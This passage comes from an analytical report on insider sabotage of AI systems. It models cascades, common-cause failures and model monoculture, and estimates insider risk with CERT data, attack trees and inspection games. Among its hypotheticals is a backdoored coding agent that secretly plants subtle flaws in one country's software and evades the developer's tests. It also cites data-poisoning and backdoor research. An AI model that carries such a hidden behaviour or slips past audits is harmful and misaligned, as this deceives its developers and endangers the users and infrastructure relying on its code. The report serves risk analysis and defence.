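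On these assumptions, about 95 per cent of the cost came from the time it took to repair the machines after the withdrawal. The last row is the most relevant to sabotage. A fault that costs each user ten cents an hour, perhaps by making software slightly slower or less accurate, would do as much damage in nine months as the whole outage, but would not prompt a congressional hearing. Sending it to 1 per cent of users first would help only if somebody noticed a problem there.

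The model weights all systems and all hours equally, which is unrealistic. An hour without a hospital's records does more harm than an hour without an office worker's laptop, and a delay that is harmless for one hour may be serious after ten. Still, the model is useful for thinking about products that share one language model, where N can be very large. According to a figure Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64 per cent of American federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. If most of them use a product built on the same language model, an insider who changes that model changes a tool in nearly every agency, without access to any agency's computers.

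### When each failure causes others

The 8.5 million computers crashed because they all got the same file from the same source, not because they crashed one another. Some of the delayed flights, however, were probably waiting for aircraft or crews that a cancelled flight had left in the wrong city. Such delays are part of a cascading failure, in which one failure causes others, which cause more.

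A branching model describes how large a cascade is likely to become. Suppose each failure directly causes r further failures on average. The first failure causes r others, these cause r² and so on, and if r is below 1 the expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If each broken system breaks r others on average, the expected total, including the first, is 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total to 5, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the total from 2 to about 1.7, so a small reduction in r prevents far more breakages when r is already close to 1. At r = 1 or above, the expected total has no limit, and a cascade may continue until there are no systems left to break.

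A company could see several failures end harmlessly and wrongly conclude that its systems were well isolated. If each failure directly causes an average of r = 0.9 others, and that number follows a Poisson distribution, a common assumption for independent events, then the first failure causes no others 41 per cent of the time. Incidents average 10 failures, including the first, but the standard deviation is 30 because many incidents are small and a few are very large.

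A fault could cascade through models trained on other models' output. For example, developers might use each corrupted model to write training data for five new ones. If each new model has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring the fault, r (the average number of new models corrupted by each corrupted one) is 0.5, and the expected total is 2 corrupted models, counting the first. At 18 per cent, r is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. At 20 per cent, r is 1 and the expected total has no limit. These probabilities are invented, but filtering the data may not keep the real ones low. Banerjee and Aarne cite the Phantom Transfer experiment, in which a language model given an exact description of the poisoning method still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

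Researchers have measured cascades more directly in teams of AI agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that an agent typically accepts a flawed input without the sanity check a human colleague might make. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents, including the critic, corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

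Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in teams of agents and tracked how many came to rely on it. They fitted a model much like those used for epidemics. In each round, an agent has probability *a* of adopting the claim from a given neighbour that holds it, and probability *d* of dropping it. The claim starts to spread if *a* × *ρ* is greater than *d*, where *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent reads all the others, *ρ* is the number of agents minus one.

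The quantity aρ/d plays the same role as r in the branching model. For decentralised teams, Xie and colleagues estimated a at 0.37 and d at 0.025. With five agents that all read one another, ρ would be 4 and aρ/d about 59, far above the threshold of 1. Agents hardly ever dropped the claim after adopting it, and between 82 and 100 per cent of them ended up holding it, depending on the shape of the network. Software that tracked each claim's origin prevented this in at least 89 per cent of runs.

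In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They ran 500 cascades with three language models and asked each agent to improve on the previous answers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed some true statements along with the false ones.

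The two results are compatible. Jamshidi and colleagues' main figures describe mistakes that models made on their own, which another model has a fair chance of avoiding. Xie and colleagues followed one specific falsehood, and observe that teams of agents filter out independent errors well. A saboteur would choose the error, so Xie and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to sabotage. It doesn't show what would happen if the agents could check the claim against a reliable outside source.

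### Backups that fail together

Engineers often protect a system with backups, but one shared fault can disable several supposedly independent parts. This is called a common-cause failure. If three backups each fail with probability 0.01 and are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The possibility of a common-cause failure makes the actual probability far higher.

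The beta-factor model, a standard tool in reliability engineering, allows for this by assuming that a fraction β of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts. With three parts and a failure probability p,

P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If β is 0.1 and p is 0.01, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007. The probability that everything fails is then roughly one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher than if the backups were independent. A fourth backup would make almost no difference, because the same cause would make it fail too. Reducing β to 0.01 would lower the probability to about one in ten thousand.

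CrowdStrike relied on development tests, a stress test, an automatic validator and four earlier threat descriptions that had worked without trouble. The validator wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values. The tests and the earlier descriptions all had a wildcard in the 21st field, so none of them could have exposed the missing value. All the checks failed because CrowdStrike did not know how many values its own sensor supplied, so having several of them gave false reassurance.

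Sabotage increases the risk, because the 0.01 in the example is only the chance that a part fails by accident. An insider who controls the shared part can make it fail, so the chance of losing all three backups becomes the chance that the insider decides to act and succeeds.

In AI, the obvious shared part is the model. Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture, an idea Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgments would, because everyone makes the same mistakes. If all institutions use the same classifier, its errors are perfectly correlated across them (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026), which corresponds to β = 1.

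Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. On the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

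They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so the difference may not all be error, but the firms' rankings were clearly not independent.

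Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of the agreement between models shows that they are alike, since even two unrelated students will both do badly on the hardest exam questions. When they adjusted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed uncorrelated because the method attributed their shared mistakes to question difficulty. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models.

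For a company that uses several models to review code, the reason they all miss a subtle flaw makes little practical difference, because a flaw that is hard for every model to spot is itself a common cause of failure. The reason matters more for sabotage. Two models that struggle with the same questions don't necessarily share a backdoor, and an insider at one developer normally can't alter a competitor's model. Using different suppliers therefore probably protects better against a planted behaviour than Kim and colleagues' figures suggest, but it protects poorly if the planted behaviour is to write flaws that every reviewer finds hard to spot.

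*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus, with agents voting on decisions, as a remedy for failures in agent teams. It cites Cemri and others, who identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of such teams and concluded that better models alone would not prevent them all. Voting should work well against random mistakes, but if all the agents run on one sabotaged model, they may unanimously reach the wrong decision.

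### A corrupted coding agent, step by step

Banerjee and Aarne begin their paper with an imagined attack that combines all of these effects. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence corrupts a leading AI coding agent in late 2028. The agent then plants flaws in American software until its developer discovers the problem nine months later. The table shows which steps have evidence.

| Step | Evidence | Support |
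|---|---|---|
| AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at leading American technology companies | Large companies had already reported 25 to 30 per cent, and the creator of the coding agent Claude Code reported 100 per cent of his own contributions in December 2025 | Good |
| Spies steal the credentials of engineers who train the model | Attackers have repeatedly stolen publishing credentials for AI software | Good for software, indirect for training systems |
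| Spies study the data filters and publish poisoned code that passes them | As few as 250 documents planted a simple behaviour in small models, and one filter failed even when it knew the attack | Partial |
| The agent writes subtle flaws, but only in American software | Fine-tuning has produced conditional insecure code, while poisoned web text has produced only simpler behaviours | Parts shown separately |
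| The developer's tests miss the behaviour | Auditors often fail to find planted behaviours, even when they know that one exists | Good |
| The attackers use the flaws to control banks, industry and military systems | None | Speculative |
| Nobody discovers the cause for nine months | CrowdStrike's mismatch went unnoticed for 142 days despite testing | Plausible |
| Victims must in effect rewrite years of infrastructure | Past recoveries relied on older copies | Probably exaggerated |

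The fourth step is the main technical gap. The agent would have to recognise the right setting and write flaws that look like ordinary mistakes, across many languages and kinds of program. Banerjee and Aarne mention recent work, Inductive Backdoors, in which a model learned a hidden behaviour although neither the trigger nor the behaviour appeared in its training data. This result makes the step more believable, since the attackers might not need an example of every flaw, but it is still far from reliable sabotage of varied real software.

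An insider on the post-training team would have an easier task than the spies, and the fine-tuning experiments assume an insider's kind of access. The evidence fits an insider, or a spy agency that recruits one, better than it fits the attackers Banerjee and Aarne describe, who are outsiders who steal access.

The scenario's sixth step does not explain how the attackers would find the flaws that the agent plants. The agent writes them into private programs at thousands of companies, and the attackers can't read most of that code. They would know that flaws existed but would have to find them from outside, one target at a time. They could make this easier by having the agent always plant the same recognisable flaw, but then defenders who found one could search for the rest. A flaw in one program also rarely gives an attacker control of everything connected to that program. The attackers might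 well break into many companies, but they would need much more than these flaws to gain "unrestricted administrative access" to finance, industry and the military at once.

A smaller version of the attack would still be serious. If the agent plants a flaw in one of every 1,000 changes, and its users accept 10 million changes over nine months, they accept 10,000 flaws. If human reviewers and automated tests catch 90 per cent of these, 1,000 remain, and the attackers need only a few in the right places.

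### What limits the damage

The CrowdStrike outage left the large majority of computers unaffected. CrowdStrike had the largest share of the market for this kind of security software, but only 17.7 per cent. Tully and colleagues detected no disruption at two-thirds of the hospitals they scanned. For this reason, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the congressional committee, called for more diversity among suppliers.

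Using several suppliers makes the worst outcome less likely, but it doesn't reduce the average harm. If everyone uses the same coding agent, and it has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, there is a 1 per cent chance that every user is affected. If five independent suppliers with the same 1 per cent risk each serve a fifth of the users, the chance that at least one is corrupted rises to 4.9 per cent, and the expected share of affected users is still 1 per cent. But the chance that all five are corrupted is only one in ten billion. A country should prefer five suppliers, because it can recover from corruption in a fifth of its software much more easily than from corruption in nearly all of it. In practice, the risk of total failure would be higher than one in ten billion, because the suppliers probably share libraries, data and contractors.

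Staged release is very effective against an obvious fault. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to a few thousand machines first, it would have seen them crash within minutes. CrowdStrike says it now releases these files to successively larger groups and lets customers choose when to accept them. A coding agent's developer can also stage its releases, but the first users would have to look for subtle flaws for weeks, and competitors may release their own agents in the meantime.

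Human checks can help identify a malicious agent as well as remove individual flaws. In the example above, reviewers catch 9,000 flaws over nine months. Each looks like an ordinary mistake, but if companies recorded which agent wrote the code and shared those records, they might see that one agent made a certain kind of mistake unusually often in certain settings. That would shorten the time to detection and reduce exposure in proportion. If reviewers correct each flaw without reporting it, as busy people tend to, the agent can continue indefinitely.

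Software companies normally keep a dated history of every change to their code, which limits how bad the recovery can be. After discovering a corrupted agent, they could return to the version from before its release and review the later changes, starting with the most sensitive programs. They would lose up to nine months of work rather than the "years of infrastructure" in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. Recovery would still be hard, because the discarded changes would include fixes for other security flaws, and a bank can't run last year's software for long. The companies would also need a trustworthy way to redo the work, and engineers who had relied on the corrupted agent might have to use a competitor's agent or write much of the code themselves.

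## How the likelihood of insider sabotage is estimated

The exposure formula estimates how much damage a bad change does. A developer deciding what to spend on prevention also needs to know how often insiders will attempt sabotage, but nobody has published a count of attempts at AI companies. Estimates therefore rely on case files from ordinary computing, simple models and a good deal of guesswork.

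### The CERT case files

The best-known data come from a study by CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to examine 49 cases of insider sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. Nearly two-thirds of the victims were in information and telecommunications, and most of the rest were government bodies or banks. One case matches the logic bomb at Omega Engineering in every detail given.

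Among these saboteurs, 86 per cent held technical posts, and system administrators were the largest group at 38 per cent. Before the attack, 85 per cent had a grievance, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of cases. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent had left the organisation, and employers had dismissed about half of them.

Employers want to know how likely an aggrieved employee is to attempt sabotage, but these figures give only the share of saboteurs who had a grievance. Suppose that a company has 1,000 technical employees, that 150 of them have a grievance, and that one employee in 10,000 attempts sabotage each year. If 85 per cent of saboteurs are aggrieved, an aggrieved employee has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of attempting sabotage each year, and anyone else has about a 1 in 57,000 chance. Aggrieved employees are then roughly 32 times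 as likely as the others to attempt sabotage, but a manager who treated all 150 as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

The same problem affects the other warning signs. Colleagues or managers had noticed worrying behaviour in 80 per cent of the saboteurs, but that behaviour included lateness, arguments and poor work, which are common in people who never sabotage anything. In 31 per cent of cases someone else, usually a co-worker, knew something about the insider's plans or activities, which is a more specific sign.

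### The cases nobody recorded

Keeney and colleagues warn that their cases may not be representative. They found the cases through news reports, court databases and the Secret Service's own investigations, so they missed any sabotage that an employer dealt with quietly or never noticed. Prosecutors had charged 90 per cent of the insiders in the sample, which is surely a much higher share than among saboteurs in general.

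CERT's later collection has the same weakness. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) describe more than 3,000 insider incidents of all kinds, including theft and fraud, in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. Requiring a court finding makes the facts more dependable, but it excludes every case without a known culprit. In August 2014, for example, someone drained the lubricating oil from a turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, shutting it down for more than four months. The operator suspected an insider, but for years afterwards investigators could not identify the person. The May 2025 change to Grok's prompt would not qualify either, because xAI never named anyone.

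Obvious damage is also more likely to reach a court than subtle damage. As a hypothetical example, if insiders committed equal numbers of obvious and subtle acts, and 30 per cent of the obvious ones but only 1 per cent of the subtle ones ended in a conviction, 97 per cent of the convictions would be for obvious acts. The CERT sample also consists mostly of obvious damage. Victims detected 63 per cent of the attacks because of an irregularity in their systems or data and 42 per cent because a system failed, with some overlap. In 71 per cent of cases, people outside the security staff, such as customers, were among those who noticed.

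Even so, the larger collection contains more cases of tampering with data than with code. Gardner and colleagues list 135 incidents in which insiders modified critical data, 91 in which they deleted it and 42 in which they inserted malicious code. A company that guarded only against logic bombs, the most famous kind of insider sabotage, would be preparing for one of the less common kinds.

Surveys ask organisations directly instead of relying on the courts, but their results depend heavily on what they count. *Understanding Insider Risk* (Osterritter, 2022) presents annual American surveys from 2004 to 2017 in which between 34 and 55 per cent of organisations reported an insider incident. Gardner and colleagues cite a Ponemon Institute survey in which 60 per cent of organisations had at least 20 incidents a year. These surveys almost certainly measure different things, and none of them gives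 a rate of sabotage per employee.

The 49 cases give a very rough minimum rate. They average seven a year, of which about six involved technical staff. If three million Americans worked in computing jobs at the time, that is two known saboteurs per million technical workers a year. The true rate must be higher, because the sample covered only certain sectors and only cases that became known. The data are consistent with a rate ten or even a hundred times higher.

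### How disappointment turns into sabotage

CERT also tried to explain how an ordinary employee becomes a saboteur. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) describes a system-dynamics model built from 30 of the 49 cases. In such a model, quantities raise or lower one another in loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, and a balancing loop counteracts it.

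The model starts with expectations. An administrator who keeps personal files on the company's machines, and hears no objection, comes to expect that freedom and perhaps more. This is a reinforcing loop, since each expectation the company meets encourages a larger one. If something then takes the freedom away, such as a new supervisor who enforces the rules, the administrator is angrier than if the company had enforced them from the start.

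Anger leads to behaviour that managers may notice, such as quarrels or missed work, and they may respond with a reprimand, a demotion or reduced access. If the employee's behaviour then improves, the feedback loop is balancing. But the punishment may also disappoint the employee again, and then the loop reinforces the anger. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the employee's personality and history. Osterritter similarly warns that monitoring and punishment alone can worsen the threat, and recommends combining them with fair treatment and support from supervisors.

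In another loop, an insider preparing an attack may create ways into the system that the employer does not know about. These make the preparations easier to hide, which may encourage the insider to go further. The employer can also lose track of access it granted. For example, a manager might give a developer the administrator's password during a busy period and then leave the company, so that nobody else remembers the developer has it.

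A small calculation shows how much forgetting can matter. Suppose a company always has K = 100 known access paths and forgets a fraction f = 0.05 of them each month, while insiders secretly create a = 1 new path a month. If it discovers a fraction r = 0.1 of the unknown paths each month, the number of unknown paths U settles where gains equal losses:

U = (a + fK) / r = (1 + 5) / 0.1 = 60

U would still be 50 if insiders created no secret paths. Moore and colleagues don't give these numbers, but their model has the same flows. The LiteLLM master key that nobody cancelled was an example of a forgotten path.

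CERT calls the last loop the trust trap. Managers who trust their staff monitor them less, so they find fewer warning signs, conclude that the risk is low and trust their staff even more. People inside the company can't tell this apart from having trustworthy staff.

The model is plausible, and several of its loops fit the cases in the court record. Davis Lu lost responsibilities and access at Eaton before he planted his code. But the model can't give a probability of sabotage, because all 30 cases ended in an attack. Many employees presumably go through the same disappointments and reprimands without attacking their employer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their findings can't be generalised to other cases with confidence. They also say that their proposed countermeasures rest on expert opinion, because the case files rarely showed whether a countermeasure had worked.

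The choice of cases may also exaggerate how common warning signs are. Moore and colleagues picked the 30 cases with the most useful information, and 97 per cent of those insiders had attracted attention for worrying behaviour, compared with 80 per cent in the full sample. If both studies used the same definition, the figure for the other 19 cases was only about 53 per cent. Those insiders may have shown fewer signs, or perhaps nobody recorded them.

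### A calculation with invented numbers

A developer can still set out its guesses in a way that shows which ones matter. Let N be the number of people who can make a damaging change alone, p the probability that each of them attempts sabotage in a given year, and d the chance that the company stops an attempt. Then

expected successes per year = N × p × (1 − d)

If each of 200 people has a 0.0001 probability of attempting sabotage in a given year, and each attempt has an even chance of being stopped, the expected number of successes is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years on average. All three inputs are illustrative guesses. The table shows the results of changing them one at a time, then all together.

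| Situation | N | p | d | Successes per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Fewer people can act alone | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 400 years |
| Attempts are ten times as common | 200 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Attempts match the rough minimum from CERT's cases | 200 | 0.000002 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 5,000 years |
| The company stops 90% of attempts | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.002 | 500 years |
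| The company stops 10% of attempts | 200 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 56 years |
| All three guesses are pessimistic | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 year |
| All three guesses are optimistic | 50 | 0.000002 | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |

The highest estimate is 90,000 times the lowest, so the formula is not much use as a forecast. It is more useful for choosing what to work on. The largest uncertainty is in p, which a company can influence only indirectly. However, the company can count N from its own access lists, and cutting N by three-quarters cuts the risk by three-quarters, whatever the value of p.

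A company's clean record is weak evidence that p is low. Suppose 200 people have worked for five years without a known attempt. The rate of known attempts could still be as high as three per 1,000 person-years, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. If the company would notice only half of all attempts, p could be as high as 0.006, which is 60 times the starting guess.

Now suppose that a second person must review each change. The reviewer misses 30 per cent of sabotage attempts and colludes with the saboteur in 2 per cent. An attempt gets through if the reviewer colludes, or if an honest reviewer misses it:

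0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314

So 31.4 per cent of attempts still get past the reviewer. If the company's other defences work independently of the reviewer, the expected number of successes falls from 0.01 to about 0.003 a year, or one every 320 years.

The estimated share of sabotage attempts that pass review depends much more on how often an honest reviewer misses them than on how often the reviewer colludes. Lowering the miss rate from 30 to 10 per cent reduces the share from 31.4 to 11.8 per cent, while eliminating collusion reduces it only to 30 per cent. If the change is so subtle that an honest reviewer misses it 90 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of attempts pass. Collusion matters more as reviewers improve, because even a reviewer who would otherwise catch everything lets through the 2 per cent of attempts in which they collude.

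The two per cent assumed for collusion is much higher than the one person in 10,000 that p assumes will attempt sabotage each year, because a saboteur may be able to choose the reviewer or may not need a willing accomplice. In a third of CERT's cases the insider used someone else's username and password, much as the attacker did in LiteLLM's October release. If "collusion" includes the use of other people's accounts and rises to 20 per cent, 44 per cent of attempts pass.

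The formula also treats p as fixed, although a review rule may deter some people and lead others to try harder if they resent it. The CERT cases do not show which effect is larger.

### Attack trees and inspection games

Security engineers often use an attack tree to compare the ways an attacker could cause a particular kind of damage. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each branch below it is a way to reach that goal. Some branches require only one of several steps to succeed, while others require all of them. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, popularised the method in 1999.

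Suppose an insider wants to make a model worse and could alter either the training code or the stored training data. Altering the code works 31.4 per cent of the time, as in the example above, and altering the data works 50 per cent of the time because fewer people check the data. An insider who knows this will choose the data. If the company improves its code review until only 11.8 per cent of attempts pass, the insider's chance of success is still 50 per cent, so the company should have spent the money on checking data instead.

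An attack tree can show a developer which route is weakest, but not how likely anyone is to take it. It also includes only the routes that the people who drew it thought of. Few people drawing a tree for secure logins in 2023 would have included a compression tool, the route Jia Tan chose.

An inspection game asks how often to check for cheating when the cheat may be anticipating the checks. Game theorists developed these games largely for arms control. In a simple version, an insider gains b from undetected sabotage and loses f if an audit catches it. If the company audits a fraction q of changes and an audit always finds sabotage, the insider expects to gain (1 − q) × b − q × f. This is zero when

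q = b / (b + f)

If being caught is nine times as bad for the insider as success is good, and audits always find sabotage, auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of changes gives sabotage a negative expected payoff. If audits find only 70 per cent of sabotage, the company must audit more than 14 per cent of changes. If they find less than 10 per cent, even auditing every change won't deter this insider. This is a serious problem when the damage to a model is subtle, because audits may rarely find it.

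If the company in this game does not commit to an audit rate in advance, each side settles on a rate that gives the other no reason to change. The company has no reason to change when an audit costs as much as it saves on average, so the sabotage rate equals the cost of an audit divided by the loss from an undetected attack. With audits at $500 and losses of $1 million, the rate is one change in 2,000. Cheaper audits lower this rate, but harsher punishment does not, because the company responds by auditing less. The company can avoid this outcome by announcing an audit rate above 10 per cent and keeping to it.

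An inspection game assumes that the insider weighs costs and benefits, but Keeney and colleagues reported that 85 per cent of the saboteurs in their sample had not considered how severe the consequences could be. The model therefore probably predicts the behaviour of a spy better than that of an administrator who has just lost his job.

### When extra guards add insiders

After the September 2001 attacks, experts told Congress that the United States should put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In response, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may make a site less secure, and gave three reasons.

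His first reason was common-mode error, which is much the same as common-cause failure. Any new guard might be an insider, and an armed guard who knows the site can do more harm than most outsiders. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, a site with 10 guards has a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one who is, and a site with 100 has a 9.5 per cent chance.

A security measure can also help an insider. After 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that a hijacker could not break down. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain, then deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board.

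For an AI developer, the danger depends on what the new guards can do. Suppose the company in the example hires 50 people to monitor its 200 engineers and gives them the same power to change the system alone. N rises to 250, and if the chance of stopping an attempt stays at 50 per cent, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.0125 a year. The monitors must raise that chance to 60 per cent to bring the number back to 0.01. If they can read records and block changes but can't make any, N stays at 200 and any improvement in detection reduces the expected number of successes. They could still abuse the power to block, but that is much easier to notice than a hidden change.

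Sagan's second reason was social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect someone else to do the work. One honest reviewer who misses 30 per cent of attempts catches more than two who each miss 60 per cent, since the pair would miss 36 per cent even if their mistakes were independent. Adding a second reviewer lets more attempts through if each then misses more than about 55 per cent. This seems quite possible in a busy company where each assumes that the other has read the code.

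The third was overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. For example, a developer with an impressive monitoring team might let more engineers change a model during training, and so offset the safety the team had provided.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the three ideas by simulating a simplified security system that adds guards. The results supported two of them, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how often real sites lose security by hiring guards, which depends on how carefully they choose the guards and how much each can do alone. Sagan's argument is a good reason to ask what access a new safeguard requires. Since a second reviewer normally has access already, the argument gives little reason to reject one.

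Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, later published a short guide to the mistakes organisations make about insiders (2014) and edited a book, *Insider Threats* (2017). Their cases come from nuclear sites, armies, laboratories and elsewhere. In many of these mistakes, managers in effect set one of the numbers in the calculation to zero or one without evidence. They assume that serious insider threats happen only in other organisations, or that background checks have removed them, which sets p to zero. They assume that staff follow the security rules as written, which makes d too high. They also assume that insiders do not conspire, although two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984.

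Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often the same assumptions are harmless. Their advice still applies well to AI companies. A nuclear site can weigh its uranium to check whether any is missing, but an AI developer has no equally simple way to check whether someone has altered a model's training.

### How AI risk work ranks insiders

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the group most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system, and rate both insiders and terrorist organisations "moderately likely" to do so. They think the threat of prosecution deters insiders to some extent, but that access and knowledge make an attack more feasible for those who are motivated. They give no probabilities, so their ratings don't show how often to expect an attack.

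The groups in the ranking also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. An engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service is both an insider and an agent of a state. A company that spent most of its money on stopping states and little on stopping insiders would leave open one of the states' better routes. The ranking is also partly a forecast, because Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage models at current levels of capability but expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

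Delaney and colleagues propose evidence that developers should give regulators about the threat, but do not rank it. They divide the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. For opportunity, they ask how many employees and contractors have each level of access, how the company monitors them, and what happened when testers played the part of a malicious insider. The answers would provide real data for N and d. For motive, they ask about background checks, breaches of security rules and how many people the company has flagged as a concern. These answers are weak evidence about p, but they are the best a company is likely to have.

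They suggest that a low number of flagged people supports the argument that a company is safe, if it also has thorough vetting and strong deterrents. CERT's trust trap is a reason for caution, because a company that barely looks for warning signs will also flag few people. Before relying on a low number, a regulator should ask how many planted warning signs the company noticed in a test.

Most of the proposed evidence about means concerns whether an internal model would help an insider build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. This evidence has little bearing on sabotage, because an engineer who maintains the training code already has the skill to damage it. Delaney and colleagues also quote a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic admits that its current security cannot defend against sophisticated insiders. This is one company's judgement of its own defences, but it suggests that estimates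 should not assume a high d against a well-supported spy.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside identify four sources of catastrophe in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023): malicious use, competition between developers, organisational risks and AI systems that escape control. Their discussion of organisational risks is mainly about accidents, and draws on Perrow's theory and on disasters such as Chernobyl. In one example, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of a model's reward and found the next morning that overnight training had made it produce sexually explicit text. An insider could make the same kind of change on purpose, so better safety practices would partly address both accidents and sabotage. But the example does not show how likely sabotage is, and an insider would probably choose a less conspicuous change.

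### Whether to plan for a catastrophe

The recorded harm is modest. In the two Chinese cases, the courts ordered payments of less than $100,000 each, and the changes to Grok's prompt mainly embarrassed xAI. No death has been publicly attributed to an insider's sabotage of an AI model.

Losses in the CERT sample are also uneven. In 42 per cent of cases the victim lost $20,000 or less, while in 2 per cent (apparently one case) the loss exceeded $10 million. If the typical loss in each band was near its middle, and the largest was only $10 million, the five or so largest losses account for more than 90 per cent of the total. When losses are this uneven, the average of a small sample depends mostly on whether it includes a rare, very large loss, and the few known AI cases could easily not include one.

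People who take the catastrophic possibility seriously argue that the harm one person can do depends on what they control. The Germanwings co-pilot was no more skilled than thousands of others, but he was alone with the controls of a full aircraft. As more companies and governments rely on the same few models, an insider at an AI developer controls more. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a corrupted model leading intelligence analysts to underestimate an enemy, and drones that do not attack certain targets.

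There are also good reasons for doubt. The known saboteurs mostly wanted revenge, computing power or attention for a cause, and few people with those motives want to cause mass deaths. To cause a catastrophe through a model, an attacker would also need several things to go right, including planting a behaviour more sophisticated than any that experiments have produced from inside a large company's training process. Some of the worst outcomes in Delaney and colleagues' report, such as an employee using a model to help develop a biological weapon, may be good reasons to worry about insiders, but they are misuse and should not raise the estimate for sabotage.

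The lack of past catastrophes is better evidence than the lack of known subtle sabotage, because people would notice a disaster even if they never found its cause, while a slightly worse model can go unnoticed forever. The evidence is still limited, because large language models have been widely used for only a few years and have had much power over other systems for even less time.

Most of the disagreement is about the chance that a successful act of sabotage leads to catastrophe. Suppose a developer expects 0.01 successful acts a year, each costing $1 million, for an expected loss of $10,000 a year. If one success in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, that adds $10 million a year, and the ordinary losses hardly matter. If the chance is one in a million, the catastrophe adds only $10,000. No data distinguish between these two chances, so anyone free to choose the number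 can justify almost any budget.

For now, the lower end seems more plausible. Banerjee and Aarne themselves judged that the models of the time could not sustain a secret loyalty, and companies still have people and older software between a model and most dangerous equipment. Both could change within a few years, so the estimate needs regular revision. Ordinary losses alone can justify closing old accounts and requiring a second reviewer, since these measures cost little and also catch mistakes. A company would need to believe the risk of catastrophe was closer to the one-in-1,000 figure to justify subjecting hundreds of researchers to the vetting and surveillance that nuclear sites use, which CERT says could create some of the resentment it is meant to detect.

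## Which safeguards would have stopped which case

Neither closing old accounts nor adding a second reviewer would have stopped every saboteur in the public record, though both require few resources. An employer also needs ways to find out what a saboteur changed and to repair it. These judgments rely on hindsight, and in most of the known cases the damage was obvious enough for somebody to notice.

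### Limiting what one person can do

Narrow access rights give people only the permissions their current work requires. In the Beijing case, Wang could delete another department's files because he had the highest administrator privileges on a cluster that his own department had left. If his account had covered only his department's directory, the deletion would have failed. ByteDance could likewise have prevented an intern from stopping other people's training jobs or changing the code they relied on.

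Anthropic published a plan for controls of this kind in October 2024 (Anthropic 2026), with several clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and tools that let researchers work without direct access to a model's weights. The drawback is that engineers have to wait for permission and can't fix a bug in a neighbouring team's code. Banerjee and Aarne recommend dividing the work on data filters between separate teams. They concede that this lowers productivity, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline, who could then do the most harm.

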